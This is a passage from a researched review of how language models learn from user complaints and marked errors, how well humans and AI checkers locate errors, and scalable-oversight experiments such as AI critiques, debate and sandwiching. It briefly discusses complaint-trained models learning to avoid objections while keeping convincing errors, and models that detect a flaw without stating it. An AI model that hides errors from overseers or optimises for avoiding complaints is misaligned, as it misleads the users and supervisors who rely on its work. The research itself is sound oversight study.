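Telling the model only that its answer was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of telling it how to fix the answer. Telling it what was wrong gave about half the benefit for Qwen and two thirds for Gemini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test telling the model only where the error was, but this would probably help more than saying the answer was wrong and less than describing the fault. The smaller model gained more, as in the repair tests on translations, because it found fewer faults by itself.

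With real complaints, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable than those for inserted faults. The judging model agreed well with human annotators on inserted faults (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The judge was also checking whether the revision did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has read the request.

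### Why the revisions can look worse

A different test mostly gave the opposite result. The judge saw two revisions of the same answer, one made with feedback and one without, and picked the better one. When the answer had an inserted fault, the judge preferred Gemini's revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%. For Qwen, it preferred the revision with feedback, by 51.2% to 34.3%. With real complaints, it preferred the revisions without feedback for both models.

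An earlier study had a similar result. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) wanted to use the content of users' complaints as well as the fact that users were unhappy. If a user asked for more detail, the model would be trained to give a detailed answer in the first place. But according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a reward model scored answers written with the help of the complaint lower than answers written from scratch.

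Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed an inserted fault, the judge picked that revision 80.9% of the time for Qwen, but only 54.6% for Gemini. For real complaints, the figures were 54% for Qwen and 34% for Gemini. They argue that a model tends to miss the same faults when judging as when revising, and so rewards better style instead. Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault unaided, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

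This is convincing for the inserted faults, where the researchers knew what was wrong. It is less convincing for real complaints, where even judgments about whether a revision had fixed the problem were unreliable. A model concentrating on one complaint may also neglect the rest of the answer, and the annotators said they couldn't rule out new faults. The study did not train a model, so it shows that complaints contain useful information but not that training on them will improve a model.

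### Turning a complaint into a training signal

The simplest way to train on complaints, which resembles RLIF, is to make the model less likely to give answers that drew complaints and more likely to give answers that drew praise. *DRIFT* (2025) uses feedback from dissatisfied users, who are plentiful, as preference training data. In both cases, the complaint applies to the entire answer, even though most of it may have been fine.

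*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to find the faulty part of a response. Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer to "Is water wet?", the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only". The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in its answer, this time with the user's reply in its context. Training reinforces tokens that become more probable and discourages those that become less probable. This should reinforce "YES" and discourage the words after it, even though the user never pointed to them.

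In effect, the model converts a complaint about a response into marks on individual words in it. This works only if the model understands what the user meant. If a user replied "that's wrong" to a long proof, the model would have little information about where the error is and might mark the wrong step.

Here too, delay makes it hard to match a complaint to the right answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi look for a complaint in the message directly after each answer, so a programmer who discovers three messages later that the code doesn't run may seem to be complaining about an answer that was fine.

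### Silence and taste

RLIF gives every action without a takeover a reward of 0, the highest possible, so it treats silence as approval. This does little harm if people miss faults at random. Pronovost and colleagues point out that a supervisor who overlooks 80% of faults reduces the average penalty for a faulty action from −1 to −0.2, so faulty actions still score worse than good ones.

However, chatbot users systematically miss some faults. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) separates failures that users react to from those they don't notice. In the second case, a user may even thank the chatbot for a wrong answer. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) includes two such patterns. In one, the chatbot states something false with great confidence and the user accepts it. In the other, the user gives up and leaves without complaining. If users never object to a certain kind of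 error, its average penalty is zero however many conversations the developers collect. Training on complaints could then make a model better at avoiding objections without correcting its most convincing errors.

Some complaints aren't about errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The recipe was a reasonable answer to the original question, and a model that learned from this complaint might give everyone vegan recipes. A filtering model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as applying to every user who asked the same question. A person who checked 165 of its classifications agreed with 86.1% of them.

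Complaints that reflect a user's preferences rather than an error can still help a chatbot adapt to that user. But a system that trains on every complaint as if it marked an error would be learning individual preferences about half the time.

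## How reliably people and models find the place

A trainer who rewards every step before a mark, or restarts the model from the marked step, relies on the mark being in the right place. Researchers estimate how often it is by comparing several people's marks on the same work, or by comparing marks with a trusted standard.

### Measuring agreement

For a numbered solution, the simplest measure is how often two markers identify the same first wrong step. *FaithSieve* (2026), which tests automatic checking of mathematical proofs, distinguishes exact accuracy from the looser binary accuracy. Binary accuracy is how often a checker correctly judges whether a proof is valid. Exact accuracy also requires the checker to identify the faulty step in an invalid proof, so rejecting an invalid proof because of a correct step does not count.

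Agreement between two people's highlights can be measured by how much the marked text overlaps. If one person marks "dicker" in the sentence "Es war ein dicker Wald" and another marks "ein dicker Wald", they share one of the three words marked in total, so their intersection over union is 1/3. The F1 score doubles the number of shared words and divides by the sum of the words each person marked, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. Overlap scores can therefore be middling even when both people noticed the same error, as they did here.

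Some agreement is luck. If two markers each flag nine solutions in ten at random, they agree 82% of the time about whether a solution contains an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two markers. Krippendorff's alpha also works for graded judgements and when some markers skipped some items.

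None of these agreement figures measures accuracy. Suppose two markers each find the step with the error in 66% of flawed solutions, independently, and never make the same mistake. They will agree on about 44% of the solutions. Two markers who share a misunderstanding could also agree on 44% and be wrong every time. Low agreement does limit average accuracy, because two markers who name different steps can't both be right. If they agree on 44% of solutions, their average accuracy can't be higher than 72%.

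### From whether to where

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how agreement changes as the labelling question becomes more specific. Three AI models wrote numbered, step-by-step solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions. In a pilot, six annotators judged the same 18 solutions. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 solutions and, separately, two language models debated the labels for all 237.

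| Question | Agreement between pairs of annotators in the pilot | Agreement between the physicists and the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which is the first wrong step? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

The pilot annotators' marks matched exactly in 51.4% of the solutions in which both sides named a step. Random marks would have matched 15.1% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.43. Agreement rose to 64.3% when marks within one step of each other also counted as matching.

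The pilot annotators argued most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach, sees that it fails and drops it. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying a bad approach is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. They also told annotators to mark the earliest false statement, even if a later one affected the answer more. In their example, the correct choice is step 2, which has a body falling from a height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final answer. Without this rule, two people who fully understood the solution could mark different steps.

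Agreement is far higher when the mistakes are simple. At least three people marked each solution in BIG-Bench Mistake, the collection of word-sorting, object-tracking and similar tasks used in the early repair test. *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) reports an alpha above 0.98, although the labellers had no prior expertise. This is good evidence that people need no special training to locate errors when they can check each step by looking at it. But the labellers could also have done these tasks themselves, so they don't count as non-experts for the purposes of scalable oversight.

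People can also agree well on a difficult subject if they have a verified answer. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), experts marked false passages in a model's Arabic answers about Islam, history, science and geography. One answer named the right chapter of the Qur'an but gave verse 29 instead of verse 77, so the mark covers only "29". Research assistants then reviewed the labels. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, and the marked passages had an average intersection over union of 0.83. Two people working separately would probably agree less, because the assistants were reviewing existing marks rather than placing their own.

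### Crowd workers, translators and readers

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, recruited 124 native English speakers online to check short AI-written hotel summaries against the hotels' descriptions. The workers marked anything incorrect, misleading or missing from the description. The researchers ran three pilots and paid a bonus for passing two attention checks, one of which was a summary of a Dubai hotel that mentioned views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed.

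Experts from the hotel-booking company reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no real error in 32. The problem was worse with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked facts as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in the description. When two sets of workers checked the same summaries, their marks agreed with an F1 of only 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones, even when the type of error didn't have to match.

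These workers seem not to have put enough effort into searching the text. Making a mark takes one movement of the mouse, but placing it correctly can require reading the whole text. Lack of expertise doesn't explain the result, since most of them could presumably have written a hotel summary.

Trained annotators disagree too. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, agreement between annotators had an alpha of 0.201 for marks and 0.542 for corrections. When the same person saw the same sentences again, alpha was 0.522 for marks and 0.820 for corrections. These values measure agreement on the share of words marked or changed in a sentence, not on which words, so two people who marked different words could still count as agreeing. The annotators therefore disagreed even about how much of a translation was wrong. Marks may be less consistent than corrections because a marker has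 to decide how bad a phrase must be before it deserves a mark. Training on these marks still improved the translation model.

In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked. They barely agreed on the exact passages and reasons, but agreed moderately on which of two answers was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). The researchers note that they hadn't asked the annotators to mark every good or bad passage. An annotator who left a passage unmarked might still accept someone else's mark on it, so the differences could reflect the range of readers' preferences rather than mistakes.

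This defence is reasonable for marks that express taste, but some training methods treat unmarked words as good, and under those methods an omission does count as a judgement. Researchers could test the claim by showing annotators one another's marks and asking whether they accept them, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not. The expert review of the hotel summaries was a similar test, and more than half of the marks failed it, although facts about a hotel are less a matter of taste. The defence doesn't work at all for the first wrong step in a solution, because under a fixed rule there is only one.

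### When the experts are wrong

Researchers usually measure accuracy against experts' answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations, with answers, from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, the model's answers matched all the corrected solutions.

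The specialists were supplying answers rather than marking steps. But if one of them had looked for the model's mistake by comparing its work with the faulty solution, they would probably have marked a correct step as wrong.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found similar problems on a larger scale. They asked physicists to review models' apparent failures on six sets of physics problems. In the three sets drawn from public sources such as exercises and exams, only 4 of 152 cases were real errors by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The researchers had selected questions on which every attempt by one model was marked wrong, so the proportion doesn't apply to grading in general. Even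 in a set of 50 condensed matter questions written by experts, the reviewers had to repair 29 and drop one.

A wrong reference answer can also mislead a marker who would otherwise have found the error. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they examined closely to be incorrect or physically defective. They then tested how a false answer affects seven AI checkers. In 177 cases, a checker had found the exact first wrong step without seeing any answer. When the researchers gave it the solution's own wrong conclusion as the known correct answer, the checker found no error in 98 of those cases, compared with two when they gave it the true answer.

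When the researchers paired sound solutions with a wrong answer presented as correct, the share of solutions that the checkers flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker blamed a step before the conclusion, even though the reasoning was sound. The experiment didn't test people, but human markers who trust an answer key could make the same mistake.

### How well models locate errors

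For Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems, most of them proofs. The researchers then tested 29 models as checkers. The scores below average a model's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on correct ones:

| Checker | Does the solution contain an error? | Which is the first wrong step? |
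|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0 | 49.4 |

Models, like people, are worse at locating an error than at telling whether there is one. The average in the last row is misleading because Llama accepted nearly every solution, which gave it almost full marks on the correct ones. Pandit and colleagues also report a harmonic mean, which is low if accuracy on either correct or incorrect solutions is low, and Llama scored 2.5 on it. Together, the average and the harmonic mean imply that Llama located only about 1% of first errors.

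Checkers that do well on older tests don't reliably do well on newer ones. A 72-billion-parameter checker trained to judge steps scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, both measured by the same harmonic mean. Hard2Verify uses harder problems and solutions from stronger models, whose mistakes can be subtler.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested whether models can find an error in a full scientific paper. They had AI models create 713 versions of machine learning papers, each with an inserted error that undermined a main claim. Each model tested could return up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, but its passages included the inserted error in only 39.1% of cases, and its top three included it in 19.2%. The researchers made the test hard by discarding errors that the model inserting them could find again, so the results understate how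 often GPT-5 would find an ordinary error. They did not compare the models with human reviewers.

Deciding whether a model has found an inserted error takes some judgement. The automatic scoring accepted a passage if its wording was close enough to the altered text or if another model classified it as a match. When people judged the same question, their agreement was 0.73 (alpha).

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues tested eight checkers, including newer models. On average, they named the exact first wrong step in 26% of flawed solutions when they had no reference answer and 38% when they had one. Individual checkers behaved very differently. Without a reference answer, Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 73% of flawed solutions and only 4% of sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of flawed solutions but also 92% of sound ones, so its flags did very little to distinguish between them.

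Research mathematics is another difficult case. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a small test of 21 proofs, in which an ordinary check of the whole proof identified the errors in 8 of 10 invalid ones. False proofs written in convincing formal language could still deceive the models.

None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, and the strongest models of late 2026 can probably locate more errors than these figures suggest. But a model that can solve a problem can't always find where someone else went wrong. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error in students' solutions even when they could see a reference solution. Models did better when they first wrote a corrected version of the student's own solution, which stayed closer to the student's approach than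 the reference solution did. A non-expert usually can't write such a correction.

### Errors without a place

When a proof by cases leaves out a case, a marker could reasonably locate the error at the list of cases, the end of the last case, or the conclusion that relies on all of them. In one Hard2Verify solution, the model split a number into an odd whole number and a remainder but never considered an even whole number. The experts marked the step as incomplete, while a fairly strong AI checker accepted it.

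Studies differ on whether an unjustified step counts as an error. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if the solution doesn't justify it sufficiently, while Yeadon and colleagues count false statements but not missing derivations. If line 4 of a proof is true but unsupported and line 7 is false, the first error is line 4 under Pandit's rule and line 7 under Yeadon's. A checker trained on one set of marks could therefore look inaccurate when tested on the other.

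In prose, people may notice the same problem but disagree about where it ends. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, had four annotators mark weaknesses in how research papers discuss earlier work. These are the results for the ten documents that all of them marked:

| Weakness | Cohen's kappa | F1 between pairs of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted citation | 0.83 | 0.49 |
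| Claim without a citation | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Unclear links between the works cited | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| No connection to the paper's own argument | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Kappa measures the annotators' agreement word by word, while F1 here is less sensitive to small differences in where a marked passage begins and ends. Unclear links had the lowest kappa but the highest F1, which suggests that annotators often noticed the same weak passage but marked its boundaries differently. With only ten documents, the exact figures are uncertain.

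A bad overall plan is even harder to mark. If a solver chooses a method that can't work, every line may be valid until the solver gives up or guesses. A guessed answer is a false statement, so under a rule to mark the first false step, the mark goes on the last line, where it adds almost nothing to a verdict of "wrong". Bekhouche and colleagues had a similar problem with answers that were irrelevant or made no sense, and their annotators marked the entire answer, which amounts to outcome feedback.

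### A mark one step late

Suppose someone marks line 4 of the algebra example as the first wrong step, when the first error is the false "− 6" in line 3. A learner that restarts from the mark keeps line 3 and rewrites line 4, so it gets x = 10 again even if it does the rest of the algebra correctly.

Suppose each line that the learner rewrites has a 90% chance of being right, and the learner never changes the lines it has kept:

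| Line marked | Lines kept | Chance of reaching x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2, one step early | Line 1 | 59% |
| Line 3, the true error | Lines 1 and 2 | 66% |
| Line 4, one step late | Lines 1 to 3 | 0% |

The early mark discards one good line, but the late mark leaves the error in the kept text, so a model that doesn't detect it there cannot succeed. Real models sometimes do detect it, which may be why some of the late restarts that Samanta and colleagues examined still succeeded.

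In training, a late mark does more lasting harm. A trainer who rewards everything before the mark makes the error "− 6" more probable and penalises line 4, a valid step. If the marks are instead used as labels to train a checker, five of the six labels are still right, but the false one marks line 3 as correct, and the checker should have learned to recognise the error from that line.

Late marks are common among AI checkers. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the checkers' responses to flawed solutions by where the mark fell:

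| Position of the mark | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| On the first wrong step | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Too early | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Too late | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No mark | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Seeing the correct answer helped the checkers notice more errors, but many of the additional marks were placed after the actual error. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the checkers may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, although their experiment can't confirm this. Human annotators often see the correct answer too, so their marks may also be too late.

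A trainer who expects late marks can restart one step before each mark. In the algebra example, this lowers the chance of success from 66% to 59% when the mark is exact, but raises it from 0% to 66% when the mark is one step late. Restarting early is therefore worthwhile if more than about one mark in ten is a step late. If each rewritten line has only a 50% chance of being right, throwing away a good line halves the chance of success, and the threshold rises to about one in three.

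### Getting better marks

Adding markers can help if they make different mistakes. If three markers each find the true step 66% of the time, err independently, and never choose the same wrong step, at least two of them name the right step in 73% of solutions. In the other 27%, no two markers agree, so the trainer can set those solutions aside. In practice people share mistakes, so the gain would be smaller and some majorities would be wrong.

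Yeadon and colleagues found 19 flawed solutions for which the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all gave the same step. On these, the checkers' exact score rose from 26% to 38% when they didn't have the correct answer, and from 38% to 63% when they did. Some of the checkers' apparent failures may therefore come from doubtful labels. But people also agree more often on obvious errors, which are easier for a checker to find.

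Running the same model repeatedly is less useful. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over 4 to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, and found almost no improvement over a single check. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a stricter rule, rejecting a proof if any of the repeated checks flags a step. Under this rule, adding checks can only increase the number of proofs rejected, including correct ones.

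How researchers ask for the error's location also affects accuracy. When GPT-5 had to label every step, and the researchers took the first one it labeled wrong, its score for locating the first error rose from 70.6 to 76.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5 to 66.1, although some weaker models did worse. Hiding the later steps doesn't seem to help. Checkers that saw a physics solution one step at a time located 20% of first errors exactly, compared with 26% when they saw the whole solution.

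Coarser marks improve agreement partly because they are easier to match by chance. In a ten-step solution, two random marks fall on the same step 10% of the time and within one step of each other 28% of the time. The rise from 43.4% to 64.3% in the physics pilot therefore overstates how often annotators were nearly right. For the AI checkers, Yeadon and colleagues corrected both measures for chance and got almost identical scores, 0.199 for exact marks and 0.201 for marks within one step, so accepting near misses made the checkers look better without showing more skill.

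The remaining option is adjudication, in which someone examines the disagreements and decides. In the physics study, the lead author did this without knowing which side had proposed which label, and set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. For most of the errors that outcome feedback can't detect, then, the standard depends on one person's decision.

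Careful review also takes a lot of time. Hard2Verify's labels went through three rounds of review and took more than 500 hours of work, or about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, marking errors in difficult proofs loses much of the advantage in effort that marking had over correcting in translation. Reviewing the marks doesn't recover errors that nobody marked. Expert review would have removed more than half of the marks on the hotel summaries, but the experts would have had to read the descriptions themselves to find what the workers had missed.

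## Overseeing work that the overseer could not do

AI models already produce some work that few people could match, and someone still has to judge it. The hope that location-only feedback can help here rests on three claims:

1. Judging work is often easier than producing it, so people can find errors in work they could not have done themselves.
2. A model can often fix an error once someone shows it where the error is.
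3. People can therefore supervise models that are better at the task than they are.

The repair tests suggest that a model can fix a marked error if it has some chance of writing the right step. If it has that chance and the marks are always right, the theorem in *Verify to Amplify* shows how a weak generator can become a reliable system. The remaining claim is that people can judge work they couldn't produce.

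### Why judging might be easier

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. One of their test tasks is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Suppose one clause holds if a is true, b is false or c is true. If the solver makes a false, b true and c false, even someone who couldn't solve the whole puzzle can see that this clause fails. Pointing to the clause is location-only feedback. It doesn't tell the solver which of the three values to change, and changing any of them may break another clause.

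*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from programming, a Python function that should create several separate empty lists but instead creates several references to one list. Few beginners would notice this by reading the code. But if someone points it out, they can check by adding a number to one list and seeing it appear in all the others.

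Several proposals for scalable oversight depend on this difference. In 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train assistants on tasks they can judge and then use the assistants to help judge harder ones. That same year Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, on the theory that refuting a false claim is easier than making it convincing. Both proposals give people help from a model instead of relying on them to mark errors unaided.

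### Where judging is not easier

The 3-SAT puzzle is a favourable case because the reader can check every clause, whereas most proofs and programs don't come with a complete list of things to check. One real flaw is enough to reject a piece of work, but approving it requires ruling out every flaw. Someone who recognises nine out of ten kinds of error will still approve work whose only error is of the tenth kind.

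Judging work can also require much of the knowledge needed to produce it. The doctoral-level annotators for ProcessBench hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve. McAleese and colleagues had contractors review code. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and about 50 minutes for each review. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than AI models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a software library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

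Time is another obstacle, even for people who could eventually find the error. Hard2Verify took about two and a half hours of expert work per solution. At that rate, 10,000 solutions would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A developer who needs that many judgements has to accept quicker and worse ones.

The most serious objection is that training on people's judgements, like training on users' complaints, removes the errors people catch and leaves the ones they miss. A test of how well people find a model's errors before this training may therefore overstate how well they will find those that remain afterwards.

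### Critiques that help people find flaws

If people miss too many flaws on their own, a model could point out possible ones and leave people to decide which are real. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that this was a video game. Nobody could have highlighted this flaw, because it is an omission.

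OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries. Unaided readers spotted the intended flaw in these 27% of the time, compared with 45% for readers who saw eight critiques.

Most of the flaws assisted readers reported came straight from the model. They adopted about as many of its critiques as the number of flaws unaided readers found. If assisted readers reported 50% more flaws in total than unaided readers, they must have found only about half as many by themselves. The help seems to have partly replaced their own searching.

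Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at stating the flaw, with no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models. So a model may have useful information about an error that it doesn't pass on to the person it is helping. Summaries are easy to judge, and OpenAI acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

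McAleese and colleagues moved to a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They needed to know where the bugs were, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones and describe them. The contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Each of its comments quoted part of the code, so people saw where the problem was, why it was a problem, and often how to fix it.

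On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own errors, they preferred model-written critiques 63% of the time. However, the model-written critiques contained invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than the human ones did. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training.

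Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. These teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT by itself and invented fewer bugs. The contractors often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, and more rarely added their own, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false bug reports.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference may arise partly because the critic flagged the worse answers, which is useful in itself, and partly because contractors found its critiques persuasive.

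This study has two gaps that matter for location-only feedback. The researchers didn't train a coding model on the improved reviews, so they didn't show that catching more bugs leads to better code. They also used short programs, and note that real bugs can span many lines and be hard to localise or explain.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied what kind of help people should get when fact-checking, in work at Google DeepMind. People judged whether single sentences in answers from Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. Because each judgement covered one sentence, a judgement of "inaccurate" also showed where in the answer the error was.

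An AI checker judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of these verdicts that agreed with the most common one. When the confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 sentences, the researchers used people's judgements instead:

| Who judged | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
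| AI checker, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the checker overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low, judging 71.3% of them correctly, compared with the checker's 60.5%. The last row of the table implies that showing people the evidence raised their accuracy on these sentences to about 85%.

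The effect of the AI's help depended heavily on what it showed the raters. Search results and quotations helped them when the checker was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. When raters also saw the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As they gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

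A very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026), suggests that a shared critique might make expert opinions more alike. Four people who rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper can't establish a pattern, but we would expect this narrower range if the critique had drawn everyone towards the same view. If several markers see the same AI-suggested location, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the location is right.

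Some current systems ask people to do more than locate errors. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people criticise a model's description of a video and the model rewrites it. Their critiques have to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. This requirement suits video, where most viewers can see what the description should have said, but it would exclude someone who can see that a proof goes wrong but can't repair it.

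### Sandwiching

Researchers testing whether people can supervise a model beyond their own ability need a way to tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021 Cotra proposed sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then check the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would judge the advice at the end.

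Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a story of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute time limit. Existing answer keys took the place of experts.

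| Who answered | Specialist exams | Long story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants learned to ask for separate facts before asking for an answer, to restart the conversation and ask again, and to request quotations they could look up in the story. These strategies often exposed errors, but nobody recorded whether participants found where the model's reasoning failed.

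The experiment was small, with four people working on each kind of question. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did too well without help to count as a non-expert. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. A real overseer of superhuman work could not do this. Even on the exam questions where participants' combined vote reached maximum confidence, they were right only 81% of the time.

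### Why the early success may not last

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations. Participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. This would be more accurate than either people or the model alone, without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

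In their own first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before consulting it to 71% afterwards, but the model alone was 75% accurate, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

Each participant saw one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of the 192 participants still answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its responses or used information in them to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong.

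People who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but no better overall.

The second study gave people more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions and researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers received research questions from the model, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Experts had judged that, whenever the model was wrong, at least one of these research questions was likely to point the freelancer in a useful direction. The freelancers with this help were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while the model's answers were right 75% of the time. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

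This is discouraging for the idea that people can find errors in unfamiliar work if they know where to look. But the questions suggested about six things to check, often fewer than half of them useful, and didn't tell people which of the model's claims was false. Marking the false claim would have been much more specific.

### Non-experts who specify instead of marking

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by asking people what they want before the model does the work. The models in the study wrote product requirements, which list what a website should do. The system breaks the document into small topics and asks the user to choose or rank options for each one. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. Later questions take the earlier answers into account.

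Researchers measured success as the share of requirements in a target document that also appeared in the finished one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this share rose from 35.9% after an ordinary conversation to 55.4%, a relative gain of 54%. The simple average of the scores for the document's five sections rose less, from about 40% to 53%. Gains were smaller with GPT-5 (33%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9%).

For those figures, a language model played the user in place of a human non-expert, with the target document representing the user's hidden wishes, and another language model scored the results. The study with real users had one non-expert, who worked on ten cases. The scores again rose as that person answered more questions, but one person's results can't show how well non-experts do in general.

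The researchers also trained the model that asks the questions. In one version, the only reward signal was a penalty each time the simulated user answered "don't care". This answer resembles location-only feedback because it identifies an unhelpful question without supplying a better one. Overall scores on the finished documents rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the target document, which a real user wouldn't have, raised them to 55.9%.

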